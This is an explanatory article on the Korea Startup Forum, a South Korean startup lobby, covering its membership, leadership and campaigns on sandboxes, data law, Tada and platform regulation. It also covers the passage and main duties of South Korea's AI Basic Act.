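# Korea Startup Forum and South Korea's AI Basic Act

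## What is the Korea Startup Forum, and whom does it represent?

The Korea Startup Forum (KSF; 코리아스타트업포럼, or "Kospo" in much of the press) is a membership association of South Korean startups that lobbies on technology law. About 50 companies founded it in September 2016, and by September 2026 it counted about 3,000 members. AI companies are only part of the membership, which grew from a base of food delivery, transport, property and finance apps. The laws KSF has lobbied on include the AI Basic Act, South Korea's general law on artificial intelligence, which the National Assembly passed on 26 December 2024 and took effect on 22 January 2026. The Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) writes the detailed rules under the Act and enforces it.

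### Founding and membership

Financial News' *"If TADA Had Succeeded"... Korea Startup Forum Looks Back on 10 Years* (2026) traces the Korea Startup Forum (KSF) to founders who saw a need to respond to regulation after the "Callbus issue". Callbus ran late-night shared minibuses that passengers ordered by app. Taxi companies objected, and in 2016 the transport ministry reserved such services for existing bus and taxi licence holders. About 30 startups began holding preparatory meetings that May, according to the startup news site Platum, and the forum held its launch ceremony on 26 September. Its first chair was Kim Bong-jin, the founder of Woowa Brothers, which runs the food delivery app Baedal Minjok.

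KSF became an incorporated non-profit in April 2018 with the approval of the Ministry of SMEs and Startups (the SME ministry), according to *Korea Startup Forum*, a description in the business directory Pubrio. It had 230 members then. Choi writes in *Kospo Surpasses 2,000 Member Companies Six Years After Launch* that KSF also changed its membership rules to admit larger technology companies and support organisations. Membership passed 1,000 in 2019 and 2,000 in 2022.

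Of the 2,000 members in 2022, Choi counts 1,947 startups and 53 "special members". The special members included Naver and Kakao, South Korea's two big internet companies, along with Google, Meta, Netflix, several banks and some venture capital firms. Kim (2021), in *5th Anniversary of Kospo Launch... "Wider, Deeper, Farther"*, describes KSF's plan for an honorary class for startups that had gone public or been acquired. The large special members do not seem to dictate KSF's position. According to 박 (2026), in *증명의 10년 넘어 성장의 10년으로…코스포, 스타트업 성장판 키운다*, KSF lists as its own work the ban on app stores forcing developers to use the store's payment system, and that ban directly affected Google.

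The sources of KSF's funding are harder to establish. Members approve the accounts and budget at a yearly assembly, but neither Kim's report on the 2021 assembly nor The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Jaewon, CEO of Ellis Group, Inaugurated as 5th Chair* (2026) gives a total or a breakdown between membership dues, money from the large special members and income from KSF's programmes.

### Chairs, board and councils

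The board nominates a chair, and an assembly of delegates from the member companies votes on the nominee. In January 2026 the board nominated Kim Jae-won, chief executive of the AI company Elice Group, as reported in The Asia Business Daily's *Korea Startup Forum Elects Kim Jaewon of Alice Group* (2026). (The English text calls Kim "one of the five chair candidates", apparently a mistranslation of "candidate for fifth chair".) Kim ran unopposed, and the delegates elected him unanimously on 26 February at a meeting of about 60 people.

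In April 2026 the board appointed five startup chief executives as directors or executive committee members, including the heads of the self-driving company Autonomous A2Z and the industrial AI company MakinaRocks, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Korea Startup Forum Appoints Five New Directors and Committee Members*.

| Chair | Company | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Kim Bong-jin | Woowa Brothers (food delivery) | 2016–2020 |
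| Kim Seul-ah, Ahn Sung-woo and Lee Seung-gun, jointly | Kurly (online groceries), Zigbang (property listings), Viva Republica (the finance app Toss) | 2020–2022 |
| Park Jae-wook | Socar (car sharing) | 2022–2024 |
| Han Sang-woo | Wizdome (commuter buses) | 2024–2026 |
| Kim Jae-won | Elice Group (AI education and infrastructure) | since February 2026 |

*Kospo Appoints New Co-Chairs from Market Kurly, Zigbang, and Toss* (Moon, 2020) reports that KSF described its 2020 joint chairmanship as a way to represent members from different industries. The arrangement also gave the chair to founders whose companies had a direct stake in KSF's causes. Toss handles its users' financial records, and KSF had campaigned for the Data Three Acts, the 2020 amendments to the personal information, network and credit information laws. The National Assembly passed the amendments a month before Lee became co-chair,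 and the detailed rules followed during Lee's term. Park Jae-wook ran Tada, a ride-hailing service that suspended its main product after a 2020 change in the law.

For most of this history, the chairs' own businesses were not AI companies. When the National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, the chair ran a commuter-bus company. Kim Jae-won, who took over five weeks after the Act came into force, has a more direct interest through Elice. Edaily's *AI 연산도 수출한다…엘리스그룹, 풀스택 AI 인프라 기업 도약* (2026) reports that Elice began as a platform for AI education, has moved into AI infrastructure and is preparing to list on the stock market. At a KSF event in June 2026, startups asked the government to become the first customer of AI startups, according to Edaily's *정부가 AI 스타트업 첫 고객 돼야* (2026). Kim has also called for an "AI technology quota system", presumably a reserved share of public purchasing. Elice sells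 computing power, so it stands to gain if the state buys more AI. This overlap of interests does not prove that Kim bent KSF's policy towards Elice, because KSF was already asking for closer cooperation between startups and the public sector under the previous chair.

A chief executive, separate from the chair, heads the secretariat. Choi Sung-jin, a founding member, held that post from 2018 until July 2024, according to *콜즈다이나믹스, 생태계총괄에 '최성진' 전 코스포 대표 선임* (백, 2026). Choi Ji-young held it at the tenth anniversary in September 2026. Much of the organisation's work is unrelated to lobbying. In August 2026, for instance, it held an orientation for 30 startups chosen for COMEUP, a global startup festival, according to *코스포, '컴업스타즈 2026' 오리엔테이션 개최…30개사 글로벌 여정 시동* (방, 2026).

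KSF groups members with a common interest into committees and sector councils. It set up six committees in 2024, including one for external policy, and at its assembly of 25 February 2025 it announced industry councils for AI, semiconductors and "deep tech" (startups built on new science or engineering). The AI council is already established in the headline of The Asia Business Daily's *Kospo Establishes AI Industry Council... Boosting New Industries* (2025), but still planned in the article itself. Either way, it came two months after the vote on the AI Basic Act, so it could not have shaped the statute, but it had eleven months to work on the detailed rules before the Act took effect. In April 2026 KSF was preparing two more councils, for defence and for "physical AI" (AI that controls robots and other machines).

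### What the headline figures count

For its tenth anniversary, KSF said that its member companies had created about 56,000 jobs and attracted about 29 trillion won (roughly 20 billion US dollars) of investment. It also counted 17 unicorns, private companies worth more than a billion dollars, among its members. KSF's wording does not distinguish between investment that companies raised before joining and investment they raised afterwards. The jobs average about 19 per company across 3,000 members, though a few large companies such as Woowa Brothers must pull that average up.

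The investment total looks odd because it has not changed since September 2023, although KSF's membership has grown by some 800 in the three years since. At that time KSF had 2,160 members, which employed 49,501 people and had raised 29.34 trillion won, according to The Asia Business Daily's *2000 Startups Join Forces to "Improve Regulations to Enable Full Potential"*. KSF may have reused the old figure, or the investment raised by new members may have matched that of members who left. Investment totals have also not always covered every member. In October 2018, when about 540 startups belonged to KSF, Platum gave a total for only 115 of them.

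So the 29 trillion won is best read as a rough estimate of the business that KSF can cite to a minister. It does not measure KSF's lobbying power, which would require a record of the bills and rules that officials or legislators changed at its request.

### The neighbouring lobbies

Readers can most easily confuse KSF with Startup Alliance, a non-profit founded in 2014 that connects startups with investors, universities, media and government. The press often quotes its survey of 101 AI companies in the debate about the AI Basic Act. In a presentation about its work, Startup Alliance (2023) lists neutrality as a keyword and calls itself "different from an advocacy group". However, it was one of KSF's special members in 2022 and has joined KSF in advocacy. In March 2020, the two and three other bodies, for business incubators, angel investors and accelerators, urged the National Assembly to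 pass a law against the theft of small companies' technology (Kim, *Venture and Startup Sector Urges Swift National Assembly Approval*). That joint statement shows agreement on one bill, and Startup Alliance's survey is evidence about the companies it asked, not about KSF's position.

The Korea Internet Corporations Association represents internet platforms, most prominently Naver and Kakao. These two companies have a voice in both that association and KSF, but a small startup may want the opposite of what they want on questions such as the market power of platforms. The Korea Software Industry Association represents software and IT service companies of all sizes, many of which sell to government. The Korea Venture Business Association, founded in 1995, is older than KSF and mainly represents companies that hold the state's official "venture business" certificate. *Leadership Changes Across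 3 Major Startup Associations in Korea* (Choo, 2025) lists it among the country's key startup support associations. A startup can belong to several of these associations. KSF, the internet association and the venture association have also campaigned together as members of the Digital Economy Alliance (디지털경제연합), a coalition of technology trade bodies.

### Access to ministers

KSF's closest tie in government is to the SME ministry, which approved its incorporation and hosted the COMEUP festival with it in 2022, as COMEUP's *Presentation Deck "Startup Valley"* (2022) records. People also move between the ministry and startup organizations. Lim Jung-wook, then a senior ministry official, presented the government's startup policy at KSF's New Year gathering in January 2025, according to Startuprecipe's *5월 일본·대만과 도쿄에서 유니콘 스타트업 포럼 열 것* (2025). By June 2026, Lim was co-head of Startup Alliance,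 as NewsTomato's *벤처투자 생태계 조성, 민간자본이 주도해야* (2026) shows.

KSF issued an official statement welcoming the appointment of Han Seong-sook, a former chief executive of Naver, as SME minister in July 2025. The statement called Han the "most suitable person" to connect policy with practice, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Korea Startup Forum Urges Minister Han Seong-sook*. It also asked for closer cooperation between startups and the public sector, and for help with growth abroad.

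Eleven days later, on 5 August, the minister met KSF's leaders. They asked for support for AI startups at every stage of growth, looser rules for startups in new industries, and help for founders who want to try again after failing. The minister promised policies whose effects people in the field would feel, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Minister Han Sung-sook of SMEs and Startups Listens to Startup Community's Challenges*. The article reports no commitment on any particular rule and no mention of the AI Basic Act.

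The meeting is good evidence that KSF has access to government, but weak evidence that it influences AI law. MSIT drafts and enforces the rules under the Act, and the SME ministry can only argue the startups' case to MSIT from inside the government. KSF discussed the Act itself with the ministries at a briefing in January 2026.

### How a bill becomes a rule, and where a lobby can act

In South Korea, the government or a group of at least ten National Assembly members can introduce a bill. The bill goes first to the standing committee for its subject, which for the AI Basic Act was the Science, ICT, Broadcasting and Communications Committee. A subcommittee reviews the clauses, and if members have introduced several bills on one subject, the committee often merges them into one. A lobby has the most opportunity to influence a bill at this stage. It can suggest wording to a sympathetic member,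 speak at a hearing, or persuade the subcommittee to drop a duty before the parties have agreed on a version.

The Legislation and Judiciary Committee then checks the bill's wording and whether it fits with other laws. The committee is not supposed to reopen the policy, but it can delay a bill, so it is lobbied both by groups that want a delay and by groups that want the bill passed quickly. In the plenary vote, a bill needs a majority of the members present, and at least half of all members must normally attend. By then, lobby groups can do little more than publicly urge members to vote for or against the bill.

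Much of what a company must do is still undecided after the National Assembly passes a law. The enforcement decree, a government regulation, fills in the thresholds, definitions and procedures that the statute leaves blank. MSIT drafts the decree for the AI Basic Act, consults other ministries and publishes the draft for comment, normally for at least 40 days. The cabinet then approves the final text without a National Assembly vote. MSIT also issues guidelines on how it interprets the law, including what counts as "high-impact AI", the Act's category for AI that may seriously affect life, physical safety or basic rights in listed fields. These guidelines do not bind the courts, and MSIT can revise them quickly. It also has some discretion over how strictly it enforces the law. A lobby that failed in committee can therefore still persuade officials to narrow a definition or promise to hold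 back fines for a time, without new legislation.

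## What did the Forum campaign for before AI law?

KSF lost its best-known fight, over the van-hailing service Tada. It got the data legislation it wanted, and the National Assembly has not passed the platform competition law KSF opposed. KSF's broadest demand was for a different way of writing regulation. Several governments have accepted that demand, but KSF's leaders were still making it in September 2026.

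### Negative-list regulation and sandboxes

In March 2020, KSF's then chief executive, Choi Sung-jin, complained in *Conditions for 'Mobility Innovation'* that most South Korean regulation uses a positive list, which forbids everything it does not permit. Negative-list regulation instead lets a business do anything the law does not forbid. Choi wanted the government to regulate only matters of public safety in advance, let companies try everything else, and add rules afterwards.

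A positive list blocked Dajayo, a startup on Jeju island that renovates empty rural houses and rents them to travellers. South Korean law has a category for rural homestays, but it requires the host to live in the house, so Dajayo's houses did not qualify. Dajayo had to stop taking guests in 2019 and started again in 2020 under a regulatory sandbox, a scheme that lets a named company test or sell a product for a limited time despite a rule that would otherwise prohibit it.

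South Korea opened its first regulatory sandboxes in 2019. A company applies to the ministry that runs the sandbox for its field, the ministry consults the agency whose rule is in the way, and a committee of officials and outside experts decides. If a rule forbids the product, the committee can suspend that rule for a trial. If no rule fits the product, it can grant a temporary permit to sell. Either permission usually lasts two years and can be extended, and the committee can attach conditions. When the permission expires, the company has to stop unless the government has changed the rule or given it further permission.

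The permission covers only the applicant, so a competitor with the same idea would need its own exemption. The Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, and Transport's *Metropolitan area demand-responsive metropolitan mobility service* (2023) records one such trial, which the government approved on 30 May 2023. It allowed a consortium of Studio Galilei and Kakao Mobility to run on-demand transport between cities and provinces within a metropolitan area. The ministry both sponsored the trial and set the rules the service needed an exemption from.

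A startup in a sandbox therefore still has to ask officials for permission, which is what KSF wants to avoid. When the transport ministry offered sandbox support to transport startups in 2020, Choi called its measures "far from sufficient". Venture Square's *코스포, '다시, 스타트업하기 좋은 나라' 혁신간담회 개최* (2025) reports that Dajayo's chief executive, Nam Sung-jun, raised two further problems at a meeting between KSF and Democratic Party lawmakers in March 2025. Central ministries run most sandboxes, and Nam wanted local governments to be able to use them too. He also asked lawmakers to look at companies whose sandbox permits limit their expansion. Dajayo's own permit had capped the number of houses it could rent out. Even if its product works, a company under such a limit cannot grow enough to show that its business is viable.

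A month later, KSF published broader proposals with Codit, a company that runs an AI platform for tracking law and policy. Their paper made five recommendations, including a law on "regulatory governance" and a feedback system for improving regulation, according to Venture Square's *Korea Startup Forum-Codyt, jointly announce the issue paper*. KSF and Codit based the paper on an OECD report that compares how countries assess new rules, consult on them and review them afterwards. This programme is more modest than a general switch to negative lists, and perhaps more practical, since the National Assembly would not have to rewrite each law that contains a positive list.

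The main argument for positive lists is that some harms are hard to undo. If a company can start before the state writes rules, customers and bystanders bear the risk in the meantime. Kim Yu-jin describes two theories behind this disagreement in *규제방식이 창업기업의 진입 및 혁신에 미치는 영향* (2022), a paper on how the style of regulation affects startups. One is that regulation is a necessary correction of business conduct that harms the public, and the other is that it results from a trade between policymakers and interest groups. KSF's complaint is strongest where the second theory fits, as when a licence mainly protects existing businesses from competition. It is weaker for products such as medical devices, which Choi acknowledges by making an exception for public safety.

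KSF's general position has prominent support. In *From Fast Follower to Innovation Leader* (2025), Kim Sejin of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, argues that positive lists worked well in South Korea's manufacturing era but now hold up new services until regulation catches up. The Korea Herald's *Sandbox, not straitjacket* (2025) called for deregulation instead of "patchwork fixes". In October 2025, President Lee Jae-myung moved towards negative-list regulation. ITIF's *Lee's Shift Toward Negative Regulation Could Propel Korea to Global Innovation Leadership* (2025) welcomed the change but warned that it depended on how ministries carried it out day to day.

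South Korean governments had made similar promises before. The government in office in 2020 had a policy of "comprehensive negative" regulation, and Choi accused it of contradicting that policy in transport law. Financial News reports that the former chair Park Jae-wook was still calling for the switch to negative-list regulation at KSF's tenth anniversary event in September 2026. He credited it for the amount of innovation in the United States, which is too simple, because American cities also license taxis and Uber spent years fighting them over it. Kim Bong-jin, KSF's first chair, said that the "Tada incident" had left founders with a psychological barrier to starting innovative services, and saw it as a bad sign that KSF was still discussing regulation after ten years.

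### The Data Three Acts

The Data Three Acts, passed on 9 January 2020, gave companies a legal basis for using personal data in pseudonymised form. To pseudonymise a record, a company deletes or replaces details so that nobody can identify the person without additional information. A hospital might replace a patient's name and phone number with a code, keep the age and diagnosis, and store the key to the code separately. The record still counts as personal information because someone with the key can identify the patient. Anonymised information, which nobody can reasonably trace back to a person, falls outside the privacy law.

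The amended Personal Information Protection Act lets an organisation use pseudonymised information without the person's consent for statistics, scientific research and archiving in the public interest. "Scientific research" includes privately funded research and the development of technology, so a startup can rely on it to build a product. The amended credit information law also expressly covers commercial statistics such as market research. Companies that want to combine their datasets must do so through a government-approved institution. The law also forbids anyone to re-identify people on purpose.

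KSF and other business groups wanted the bills passed because companies could not tell how much data processing the old law allowed without fresh consent. This was a bigger problem for startups than for Naver or banks, which already had millions of customers to ask and lawyers to advise them. The Asia Business Daily's *At the Crossroads of the Data Economy* described the bills, which had spent 14 months in the National Assembly, as a first step into the "data economy" and welcomed the merging of privacy rules scattered across several laws.

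Privacy and civic groups, including People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy and the Korean Progressive Network Jinbonet, objected to the same provisions. They argued that "scientific research" was so broad that companies could exploit customers' data for profit without asking them. They also warned that combining datasets makes people easier to identify, since a birth year, a neighbourhood and a few purchases may together identify one person. Once a company had pseudonymised someone's data, the law also took away several of that person's usual rights over it, such as the right to have it deleted.

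These objections went to court when subscribers to SK Telecom, the country's largest mobile operator, sued for the right to stop the company from pseudonymising their data. Two lower courts ruled for them in 2023, but the Supreme Court reversed the decision in July 2025. The National Assembly loosened the privacy law further in August 2026, when it passed an amendment that allows the use of personal information to develop AI in the public interest, according to the privacy regulator's *The PIPA Amendment Bill for AI Development Passed at the National Assembly* (PIPC, 2026).

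KSF got the result it wanted on data, but many others wanted it too. The Korea Chamber of Commerce and Industry lobbied hard for the bills, the government backed them, and the Korea Venture Business Association welcomed their passage the next day, according to Moon's *Venture Business Association "Welcomes Passage of Benchok Act and Data 3 Acts*. The bills would very likely have passed without KSF.

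Two months later, on 12 March, KSF urged both main parties to take up another set of technology bills, Buaeri reports in *Kospo Urges Passage of Electronic Signature Act*. The bills would lapse if the National Assembly did not pass them before its term ended in May 2020. One would abolish the special status of the state-accredited digital certificates that South Koreans had long needed for online banking and government services. Another would revise the law on promoting the software industry. A third would rewrite the Framework Act on National Informatization to provide a basis for supporting the AI industry and training its workers.

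KSF called the bills "non-contentious", and the science and ICT committee had already approved them. KSF was asking lawmakers to schedule the bills and sought no changes to the text. The National Assembly passed all three on 20 May 2020, at the last plenary session of its term.

### Tada

KSF faced its most powerful opponents in the campaign over Tada, a van-hailing service. VCNC, a subsidiary of the car-sharing firm Socar, launched the service in October 2018. Passengers used an app to call an 11-seat Kia Carnival van with a driver. *Tada forced to end van-hailing service in April* (Baek, 2020) reports that more than 1.7 million people used it, many of them tired of taxi drivers who drove recklessly or refused to pick them up.

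Tada's drivers did not hold taxi licences. South Korean law reserves paid rides for licensed operators and generally bars car rental companies from supplying a driver. However, it made an exception for rental vans with 11 to 15 seats, as Reuters explained in March 2020. The exception was meant to help groups of tourists, but VCNC relied on it by treating each ride as a very short van rental with a driver included.

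Taxi drivers called Tada an illegal taxi business. Their argument had some force, because the state limits the number of taxis and regulates their fares, and many owner-drivers had paid a retiring driver a large sum for a licence. Tada competed for the same passengers without those costs or limits. Choi answered that the government had caused the taxi industry's problems by licensing too many taxis and regulating them in such detail that they stopped competing on quality.

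In October 2019, prosecutors indicted Lee Jae-woong, chief executive of Socar, and Park Jae-wook, chief executive of VCNC, for running a transport business without a licence. On 19 February 2020, the Seoul Central District Court acquitted both, accepting that Tada's contracts with its users were rentals. An appeal court agreed in 2022, and the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals on 1 June 2023.

By then the law had changed, so the service could not resume despite the acquittals. In the same month as the indictments, the Democratic Party lawmaker Park Hong-geun had introduced what became known as the "Tada ban", an amendment to the Passenger Transport Service Act. The National Assembly passed it on 6 March 2020, two weeks after the first acquittal. It allows a rental van to come with a driver only if the customer hires it for tourism for at least six hours, or picks it up or returns it at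 an airport or seaport. VCNC ended its main service, Tada Basic, on 10 April. The Constitutional Court upheld the amendment in 2021.

The transport ministry denied that it had banned anything. The minister, Kim Hyun-mi, said there was no need to complicate the law "just to ban 'Tada'", Lee reports in *Kim Hyun-mi, "'Tada Ban Law' Is Not True"*. The amendment also created a licence for "platform transport businesses". Tada could apply for one if it paid a contribution for its vehicles and accepted a government limit on their number. Four taxi organisations welcomed the law as a way to end "unnecessary social conflicts".

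KSF criticised this new licence as much as the ban. Lee's *Will the Future of Korean Mobility Be Bright* quotes KSF as saying that the government had seized "life-and-death control" over new transport companies, as it already had over taxis. KSF predicted that the cap on vehicles and the contributions would keep out companies without much capital. On 17 March the ministry promised transport companies lower contributions for early-stage startups and help through the sandbox, according to Buaeri's *Ministry of Land Meeting Without 'Tada'*. This softened one part of the law that KSF had attacked, though transport companies at the meeting had themselves asked for lower contributions.

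KSF's prediction seemed accurate two years later. The Asia Business Daily's *Promised to Create More Tada Services... Reality Is a 'KakaoTaxi Kingdom'* reported in January 2022 that franchise taxis run by large companies had grown quickly, while startups had more trouble entering the market. The amendment is probably not the only reason. Kakao already had the leading taxi-hailing app before 2020, and the pandemic cut demand for rides just as the new rules arrived.

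Transport companies disagreed about the law. A week before the vote, seven of them, including Kakao Mobility, KST Mobility and Buxi, urged the National Assembly to pass it. Lee's *7 Mobility Platform Companies Urge National Assembly to Pass Tada Ban Law* reports their argument that they had invested based on the government's plans and might go out of business if the bill failed. Some had been securing taxi licences in preparation, and the companies had a commercial interest in seeing Tada held to the same rules.

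It is unclear whether KSF's own members were divided in this way. The seven companies signed in their own names. Kakao Mobility's parent company was a special member of KSF by 2022, but that doesn't show which companies were members in early 2020. Either way, KSF's statement did not represent all young transport companies.

### Platform competition law

In December 2023 the Fair Trade Commission, South Korea's competition authority, announced a plan to designate a few powerful online platforms in advance and apply special rules to them. The rules would stop these platforms from favouring their own products, tying one product to another, discouraging users from using rival platforms, or demanding terms at least as good as those sellers offer elsewhere. The Center for Free Enterprise's seminar report on platform regulation notes that a platform could escape a prohibition by proving it had a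 good reason for its conduct. The plan drew on the European Union's Digital Markets Act and on German law.

The Commission wanted to act faster. Under ordinary competition law, it has to define a market in each case and prove that the company dominates it, and a smaller rival may go out of business before the Commission finishes. Observers expected the plan to cover Apple, Google, Naver and Kakao.

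KSF opposed the proposed Platform Act, although the large platforms it would regulate are not startups. At a seminar on 31 January 2024, Choi Sung-jin argued that special rules for companies above a certain size would make investors associate growth with trouble and discourage them from funding platform companies at all. Choi added that Naver and Kakao buy more South Korean startups than anyone else, and that they might stop if they feared criticism for expanding into too many fields. Founders and investors would then lose their most likely way of cashing out. The Asia Business Daily's *Platform Act to Restrict Startup Growth... Reasons for Investment Also Disappear* quotes Choi as saying that "startups, investors, and the entire ecosystem" opposed regulation of large platforms.

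That was an exaggeration. Startup Alliance, which co-hosted the seminar, had just surveyed 106 startup founders and chief executives about the plan. Platum's *Majority of Platform Startups are Negative* gives the negative share as 52.8%, a narrow majority. Naver, Kakao and Google were also special members of KSF in 2022, so KSF was defending its own members. The argument about acquisitions may still be right, but a startup that hopes Naver will buy it has different interests from one that competes with Naver.

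Startups that compete with large platforms have a straightforward case for regulation. A platform can copy a startup's product, rank its own version higher in search results and make it hard for customers to leave. The startup may need protection long before it is big enough to be regulated. KSF accepted this reasoning when it backed the app store payment ban. Its objection in 2024 was to designating companies in advance. Choi's argument depended on how investors would react, which is difficult to test before a law exists.

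The Commission soon began to retreat, saying on 8 February 2024 that it would look for alternatives to advance designation. The Asia Business Daily's *Core 'Pre-Designation' of Platform Act Under Review* attributes the change to strong opposition from industry. Lee's (2024) *Lessons from Korea's Roller-Coaster Ride Toward Platform (Non)Regulation* explains that in September the Commission dropped the plan altogether and proposed amending the existing competition law instead. Under the amendment, the Commission would decide whether a platform was dominant only after suspecting it of misconduct.

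KSF can claim some credit for this result, but how much is unknown. Foreign businesses were also lobbying. Two days before Choi spoke, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce called such proposals "deeply flawed" in *U.S. Chamber Warns Against Rush to Pass Korea's Online Platform Competition Promotion* (2024). American pressure has since become a bigger obstacle to platform legislation. In a November 2025 joint statement on trade and investment, South Korea committed to ensuring that its digital laws do not discriminate against US companies, according to ZDNet Korea's *성급한 플랫폼 규제, 한미 통상 마찰 부를 수도* (2026).

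In September 2026, small merchants' groups and lawmakers from the ruling Democratic Party were still demanding that the National Assembly begin work on a platform act and a cap on delivery app fees. They said that individual shop owners could not bargain with the apps and that self-regulation had failed. ZDNet Korea's *온플법 다시 입법 압박* (2026) reports that one of the lawmakers, Kim Nam-geun, blamed the delay on trade officials' worries about the United States. Kim had co-hosted KSF's meeting on regulatory reform the year before, so some politicians evidently support both startups and platform regulation.

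By November the ruling party and the SME ministry had turned to a less prominent option, amending the Win-Win Cooperation Act, a law on relations between large and small companies, according to ETNews's *정부·국회, 온플법 건너뛰고 상생협력법 개정 추진하나* (2026). Platform companies object that the amendment would give the government wider powers to investigate them and require them to disclose information about their transactions. This puts KSF in an awkward position, because the SME ministry is its closest partner in government. At a seminar on 3 December, a ministry official promised to rely mainly on incentives and look for ways to avoid burdening platforms further.

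At the same seminar, Kim Min-ki of the university KAIST counted 72 bills on platform transactions since November 2018, spread over 27 laws and four committees. ZDNet Korea's *"플랫폼 중복 규제에 기업 부담 가중"* (2026) reports that none had passed. Kim also explained why a commission cap might not help restaurants. Cutting the rate from 9.8% to 7.8% saves a restaurant 400 won on a 20,000 won order, but if the app adds 500 won to the delivery charge, the restaurant is 100 won worse off. Supporters of a cap know about this problem, and some want the cap to cover all charges combined.

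Another 2026 proposal, the draft Platform Industry Promotion Act, would support platforms instead of restricting them. Its 19 articles include provisions on support for smaller companies, training and a legal basis for self-regulation. Digital Today reports that eight researchers at Startup Alliance, not KSF, wrote the draft. An MSIT official agreed that promotion was worth discussing but said that many of the provisions overlapped with existing laws and that the ministry was considering its own bill.

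## Why did startups want the AI Basic Act passed in 2024, and on what terms?

The startups that spoke publicly about the AI Basic Act in 2024 wanted the National Assembly to pass it quickly. They expected it to bring state support and settle which rules applied to them, and they hoped its duties would stay light. The Act that passed bans nothing and carries small fines, but it requires companies in fields such as hiring, lending and medicine to follow many procedures.

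### KSF's position in 2024

KSF's position in 2024 is hard to document. The main press reports on the bill quote founders, unnamed industry officials and other associations, but no KSF statement. KSF may have published one on its website or signed one with other groups. Without a text, we can't say when it did so, with whom, or whether it asked for minimal obligations. Its earliest press comment on the Act seems to be from its chief executive, Choi Ji-young, in The Asia Business Daily's *Ahead of the World's First AI Framework Act* in January 2026.

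KSF probably favoured the bill, as it had favoured the technology bills of 2020, but that precedent does not show which duties it would have accepted in return.

Kim Dong-hwan, chief executive of the AI startup FortyTwoMaru, said on 17 December 2024 that it was right to pass the Act quickly and discuss copyright, portrait rights and the use of data for training afterwards, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Only the National Assembly Plenary Session Remains for the 'AI Basic Act'*. He also suggested direct subsidies, and research funding that tolerates failure. An official at another startup wanted companies to verify their own systems, alongside national standards and a certification scheme. An unnamed industry official was more cautious, saying there was "little disagreement" because the bill contained only basic content, but that companies would object if later policies turned into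 regulation.

The clearest request for minimal obligations came from a large company. At the first public hearing on the bills, on 24 September 2024, Bae Kyung-hoon, the head of LG AI Research, suggested a minimal set of standards (The Korea Times, *First public hearing on AI law held in National Assembly*, 2024). The following July, Bae became minister of science and ICT, heading the ministry that enforces the Act.

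### Why companies asked for a law

Lawmakers had already failed to pass an AI bill introduced in December 2022. It would have created a government body to promote AI, funded research, and let companies develop technology first and face regulation afterwards. This last provision resembled the negative-list regulation that KSF had long wanted. Civic groups strongly opposed it, and the bill lapsed when the Assembly's term ended on 29 May 2024. Only one of the seven lawmakers who had proposed the bill won a seat in the next Assembly, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act and Dangun Law Repeal Bills Also Fail*.

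An industry source told the newspaper that companies could struggle to survive if later rules forced them to shut down services. This risk is greater for a startup with one product than for a company like Naver. A hospital or bank may hesitate to sign a three-year contract for software that could become illegal in the second year, and an investor cannot estimate the cost of complying with a law that does not exist. The science and ICT minister, Yoo Sang-im, also argued after the vote that the Act would reduce uncertainty and encourage investment. Neither he nor the industry source named a contract or investment that a company had lost for lack of a law.

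State support was a more concrete attraction for startups, and at least one lawmaker had a local reason to offer it. Jo In-cheol, a Democratic Party lawmaker from Gwangju, wrote support for AI clusters and test facilities into one of the bills. Gwangju had invested 426.5 billion won in such a cluster since 2020, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Jo Incheol*.

A general law could also prevent a patchwork of stricter ones. By late 2024 lawmakers had introduced 19 AI bills, some of which would have banned certain kinds of AI. The culture ministry also wanted AI companies to disclose what they had trained their models on. Startups had reason to prefer a single law under MSIT, whose job includes promoting the industry.

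### From 19 bills to one

Of the 19 bills, five came from the People Power Party (then in government), twelve from opposition lawmakers, and two from both sides together, according to Shin & Kim's Korean summary. On 13 November 2024, the policy chiefs of the two main parties agreed to pass an AI law. The subcommittee of the science and ICT committee approved a merged bill on 21 November.

The subcommittee dropped the provisions on "prohibited AI" because companies feared excessive regulation, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act and Mobile Phone Subsidy Law Abolition Bill, 'Green Light'*. This is the clearest sign of industry influence on the text, though the article does not say which companies or associations lobbied for it. The merged bill still made companies responsible for high-impact AI and let MSIT investigate them, a power that the People Power Party lawmaker Park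 Jun-tae later complained was not in the original text.

The full committee approved the bill unanimously on 26 November, according to Yulchon's *The National Assembly Passed the Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A week later, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law, and the impeachment crisis that followed put the bill in doubt. On 11 December, the science minister asked reporters for their support and said the country needed the law quickly, as The Asia Business Daily's *Minister of Science and Technology Yusangim* (2024) reports.

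The Legislation and Judiciary Committee approved the bill on 17 December after arguing about three points, which The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee* describes:

- **Defence.** Article 4 exempts AI for defence or national security, and leaves the government to define the exemption by decree. The Democratic Party lawmaker Kim Yong-min asked whether it could cover the tracking of lawmakers' locations, which Kim said had happened under martial law. Yoo answered that separate legislation could deal with defence. The government was still planning such a law in November 2026, according to 김 (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*.
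- **Investigations.** Park objected to MSIT's new power under Article 40.
- **Copyright.** A culture ministry official asked for a duty to disclose a list of the data used to train generative AI. Yoo replied that the acting president had settled the matter that morning and that the official had gone outside the chain of command. The duty stayed out of the Act.

On 26 December, 260 of the 264 members taking part voted for the bill, as Andrews writes in *South Korea's AI Basic Act puts another AI governance regulation on the map*. The large majority shows that the parties agreed on having an AI law, but it is weaker evidence that they agreed on the details, many of which the bill left to the enforcement decree.

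### What the Act requires

The Act places its duties on "AI business operators". These include companies that develop AI, such as Naver and OpenAI, and companies that build products on someone else's AI. A Shin & Kim newsletter from February 2026 gives Wrtn Technologies, which offers a writing service based on AI models, as a likely example of the second group. Someone who uses an AI tool to make a video is a user and has no duties as an operator.

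Shin & Kim's *National Assembly passes the AI Basic Act* (2024) sets out the main duties:

| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | Companies whose products use generative or high-impact AI | Tell users in advance that the product uses AI; label generated output; disclose that deepfakes are artificial |
| 32 | Providers of very large AI systems | Identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life; monitor it; report the results to MSIT |
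| 33 | Companies that offer AI products or services | Check in advance whether the AI is high-impact, asking MSIT to confirm if necessary |
| 34 | Companies that offer high-impact AI | Manage risks, explain the system, protect users, provide human oversight and keep records |
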